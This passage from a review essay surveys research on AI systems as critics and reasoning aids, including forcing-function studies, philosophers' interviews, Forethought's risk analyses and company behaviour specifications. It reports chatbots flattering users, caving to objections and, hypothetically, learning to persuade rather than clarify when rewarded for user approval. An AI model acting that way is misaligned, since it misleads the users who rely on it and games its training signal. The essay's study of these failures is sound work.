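*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test described here, with 214 people. Each person saw five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, and decided whether the draft was ready to use. The researchers had planted errors in three of the five. Before deciding, one group identified the assumptions behind steps in the plan, choosing from options that included a wrong one. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no questions.

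The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it is better to have people analyse an argument than test a hypothesis. But the assumption group may have done better simply because its questions were more specific. GPT-4o wrote them for each step, while the "what if" questions came from a template. The councillor would surely learn more from "Does this step assume that passengers still buy tickets?" than from "What if this step fails?"

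A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. Questions about assumptions roughly halved the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with no questions. The adjusted results also reverse the finding that people judged the faulty drafts less accurately than the sound ones. A likely cause of both reversals is that someone coded right answers as wrong and vice versa. Ghosh and colleagues also describe the two analyses as consistent, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, the questions about assumptions did help compared with having none, but otherwise they may have done harm.

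People's opinions of the questions were a poor guide to how well the questions worked. People who answered both kinds rated the questions more helpful than people who answered only one kind did, but they did not judge drafts significantly more accurately.

Designers have long worried that people will resent this sort of interruption. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating. People in the new study reacted more mildly. Of the 12 who tried the designs in interviews, only one preferred no questions at all, in order to "concentrate on the task without extra steps". Two would leave the questions out of everyday tools. But the researchers were paying these people for an hour of their time, and someone with a deadline may be less patient.

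### What philosophers wanted from a critic

Provocations and forced questions are meant to improve how people read AI output. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) instead examined the model's flaws as a conversation partner. They interviewed 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments, and had those with little experience of chatbots try GPT-4 during the interview. None of the philosophers thought models could reliably help with the difficult part of their work.

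The philosophers complained that the models had no views of their own and took no initiative. The models presented every side of a question blandly, and one philosopher called them "cowardly". They also gave in too easily, apologising and changing their answer without dealing with the objection, so some philosophers could talk a model into contradicting itself within one conversation. Philosophers often start with a vague sense that something is wrong, and a colleague will ask about it or suggest another way to look at it. The models instead waited for a well-defined question and then returned a finished answer.

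Ye and colleagues call the missing qualities selfhood (stable beliefs and memories that inform judgements) and initiative (pursuing goals the user didn't set). They propose a role for each useful combination. The last column applies the roles to the councillor's plan.

| Role | Selfhood | Initiative | What it might do with the bus plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocutor | High | High | Disagree that motorists should pay, ask her to defend the charge, and return to her answer a week later |
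| Monitor | Low | High | Add notes in the margin from several viewpoints, including questions about her method |
| Respondent | High | Low | React to the draft as a committed opponent of parking charges would |

Nobody has tested the roles described in the study, and its interviews are old. Chatbots can now remember past conversations, which the philosophers wanted, but OpenAI found that memory sometimes made its model more sycophantic. A model with firm opinions is useful only if it changes them for good reasons. Otherwise it will raise more objections but not better ones, much like the models that researchers told to be harsh about research proposals. Because chatbots can shift people's political views, an Interlocutor that argues for the same opinions with millions of users could do more harm than a bland chatbot.

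The Respondent seems the safest of the three, because the user chooses its point of view and so knows what it is. Ye and colleagues suggest that if a Respondent representing a repugnant position responds favorably to a philosopher's argument, the philosopher might want to restate the argument more carefully or narrow its scope.

### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

Other proposals aim to improve how a whole society reasons. In *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk, the head of Elicit, which makes AI tools for searching scientific literature, divides these projects into those that would make everyone better at reasoning and those that would help people understand things better than anyone does now.

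People read claims without knowing what is missing from them. One proposal to address this would extend the notes that readers add to misleading posts on the social network X. While someone reads a news site, a browser extension could show context that would change how they interpret a claim. Another proposal is a small label beside each person on social media showing how truthful they tend to be, based on several hundred of their past claims.

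Nobody can read all the evidence relevant to a question such as what would happen if California tried to secede. Elicit is developing a tool to extend human reasoning past this limit. The tool asks the user which sources and outcomes matter, then produces a table of possible outcomes with probabilities. Clicking on an entry shows the quotation behind it. The talk offers examples but no test of whether the forecasts are right.

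The little evidence on AI critics suggests that they help beginners more than experts. People who knew nothing about charities learned something from the provocations, while experts had already thought of the same points, and professional philosophers found GPT-4 boring. But beginners are also less able to recognise a bad objection, so they are easier to mislead.

An essay on an online forum argues for a more ambitious design, "AI intellectuals" that would provide the strategic analysis people now get from prominent commentators. Its author argues that the best commentators mostly use public information and careful analysis, which software could imitate. The author expects these systems to improve gradually, as self-driving cars have, and to become useful well before they surpass people. The problem the author wants to fix is that people already defer to human experts who are often biased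 or wrong.

A commenter objected that nobody can easily test answers to strategic questions, so people may never have good reason to trust the system. The author replied that human intellectuals are just as untested, and that most prominent ones would refuse a test. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could test both. This reply is reasonable for questions that events will settle, but no market can settle whether a policy is fair. In a related discussion, another critic complained that they could not give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy verdict, and saw almost no improvement in this ability. The steady rise in scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggests that the critic was too pessimistic about the trend, but TASTE's results support the complaint about verdicts.

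Even a successful AI intellectual would not work as a sparring partner, because people would mostly defer to it. The essay compares this to trusting electrical engineers with the inside of a computer. *Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought* (Parsons, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It lists eight judgements that users should keep for themselves, including whether to involve AI at a given step, which assumptions to build on, what to check and which conclusions to take responsibility for. It recommends software that displays its assumptions and asks for the user's endorsement before they share the result. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, though researchers could look for these judgements in people's prompts and drafts.

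### How tools for better reasoning could go wrong

Forethought, a research organisation, supports work of this kind but has described how it could fail. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI will do a growing share of the work of building reasoning tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong one quickly. The difficulty would be making sure that the tools lead people towards the truth and that people trust the right ones.

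The first of their two main worries, which they call epistemic misalignment, is that a tool could steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing, especially on questions where nobody can check the answer. Suppose a developer trains a model to clarify philosophical ideas and rewards it when users say an explanation helped. Users can't easily tell a clarifying explanation from one that just feels satisfying, so the model may learn to be persuasive. Forecasting tools carry less of this risk, because events eventually show who was right.

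The second worry is trust lock-in. People trust and adopt tools that many others already use, so a mediocre early tool could become the standard and then recommend itself over better ones. Forethought also worries that people's own critical reasoning will weaken.

Forethought's proposed remedies include tools that outsiders can audit, and development by organisations that don't profit from attention or political influence. Those organisations often have less money, so Forethought suggests they could focus on publishing evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building their own.

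Lukas Finnveden had earlier suggested what such evaluators might measure, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). They could check whether a model tells different audiences contradictory things, or becomes evasive on topics that affect its maker's business. They could also have people talk to a model about a subject and then answer related questions. If people do worse after the conversation, the model may be misleading them. This test would catch misleading selections of true facts, which checking each claim separately would miss.

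He also wants AI to be better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, and pointed to an earlier test in which models seemed to have this advantage. But in the later conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at rebutting them. Simply making a tool more persuasive would not give it an advantage when arguing for the truth.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, are researchers at Google who ask what an AI would need before people could reasonably trust it as a source of knowledge. They are concerned with systems that investigate questions with little human input, and they list three requirements:

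- Competence that people can verify. The AI should be able to separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why experts disagree.
- Falsifiability. The AI should show how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would prove it wrong.
- Good intellectual conduct, including truthfulness, honesty about the limits of its knowledge and willingness to revise its conclusions.

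Falsifiability would help the councillor most. If the model said "This plan will fail if most new passengers used to walk" instead of "This plan is weak", she would know what to ask in a survey and could check the verdict almost as easily as a critique. However, Marchal and colleagues warn that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story it produced afterwards. They also cite evidence that the mere presence of a detailed explanation can make people trust a system too much. Their framework combines existing research with proposals, and they haven't tested whether a system that met all three requirements would improve people's judgement.

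### The companies' written rules

A chatbot's behaviour depends on how its developer trains it as well as on the software around it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that set out how their models should behave.

*Claude's constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models, but not all of its specialised ones. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the document explains the values the company wants Claude to have and gives advice on trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. A passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* justifies honesty by its central place in human ethics and by Claude's unusual position and influence in society.

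Anthropic also has a category of "performative assertions", which thezvi describes as things Claude says while playing devil's advocate or another character. These don't count as lies, so Claude can argue against a user's idea without believing its own objections. But this means an objection made on request isn't evidence that Claude would give the same assessment if asked for its honest view, so a user should ask for the two separately.

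OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec is organised somewhat like a rulebook and has a section headed "Seek the truth together". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules in the February 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised. Each rule has a level that determines who can change it. These three were at user level, and OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of the Spec, so the rule against flattery appears to have been a default that a user could switch off.

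Two months after publishing that rule, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for flattering users. Outsiders can use a written rule to see what a company is aiming for and to complain when the model falls short, but they still have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

### Would people use an AI that disagrees with them?

The commercial objection to all these designs is that people prefer agreeable systems. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies higher and were more willing to use the model again. A company whose chatbot challenges its users may therefore lose them to competitors. Marchal and colleagues accept that users may find an alternative point of view irrelevant or pedantic even when it would improve their thinking.

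One option is to let users choose whether to be challenged. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, mentions a design by Ayyappan and Joyner in which students switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question". This accommodates people who just want an answer, and Ye and colleagues agree that users should consent to being challenged. But most people may never choose to be questioned. In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, most people with an assistant mainly asked it for answers.

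Marchal and colleagues point out that people also have conflicting wishes. Someone may want an answer now but also want to understand the subject a year from now. A thumbs-up button records only the first wish. They suggest that instead of offering to turn a user's notes into a finished essay, an assistant could ask what the user thinks of the structure, if the user wants that kind of help. A company would have to measure satisfaction over months to find out whether users were glad of this approach.

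Public comparisons of models could also change companies' incentives. Elicit's head wants a dashboard showing how sycophantic each model is and how that changes over time. It could also show whether events to which a model assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and whether the model is biased towards the company that made it. He expects companies to respond once the results are widely known. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update gives this some support, but that update's flattery was blatant, and users are less likely to notice and complain about milder flattery.

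The best evidence against the objection comes from Google's paper-checking tool. It did little except find fault with people's work, yet more than 90% of the authors who answered the surveys said they would use it again. They had asked for criticism, and they knew that reviewers would soon read the paper whether or not the tool praised it. Similarly, participants in the shortlisting study would not think hard about a film night, but one said they would double-check anything a boss might see. So there may be a good market for AI critics among people whose work someone else is about to judge. Allan Brooks had no reviewer waiting for his theory, and his chatbot could keep flattering him for three weeks.
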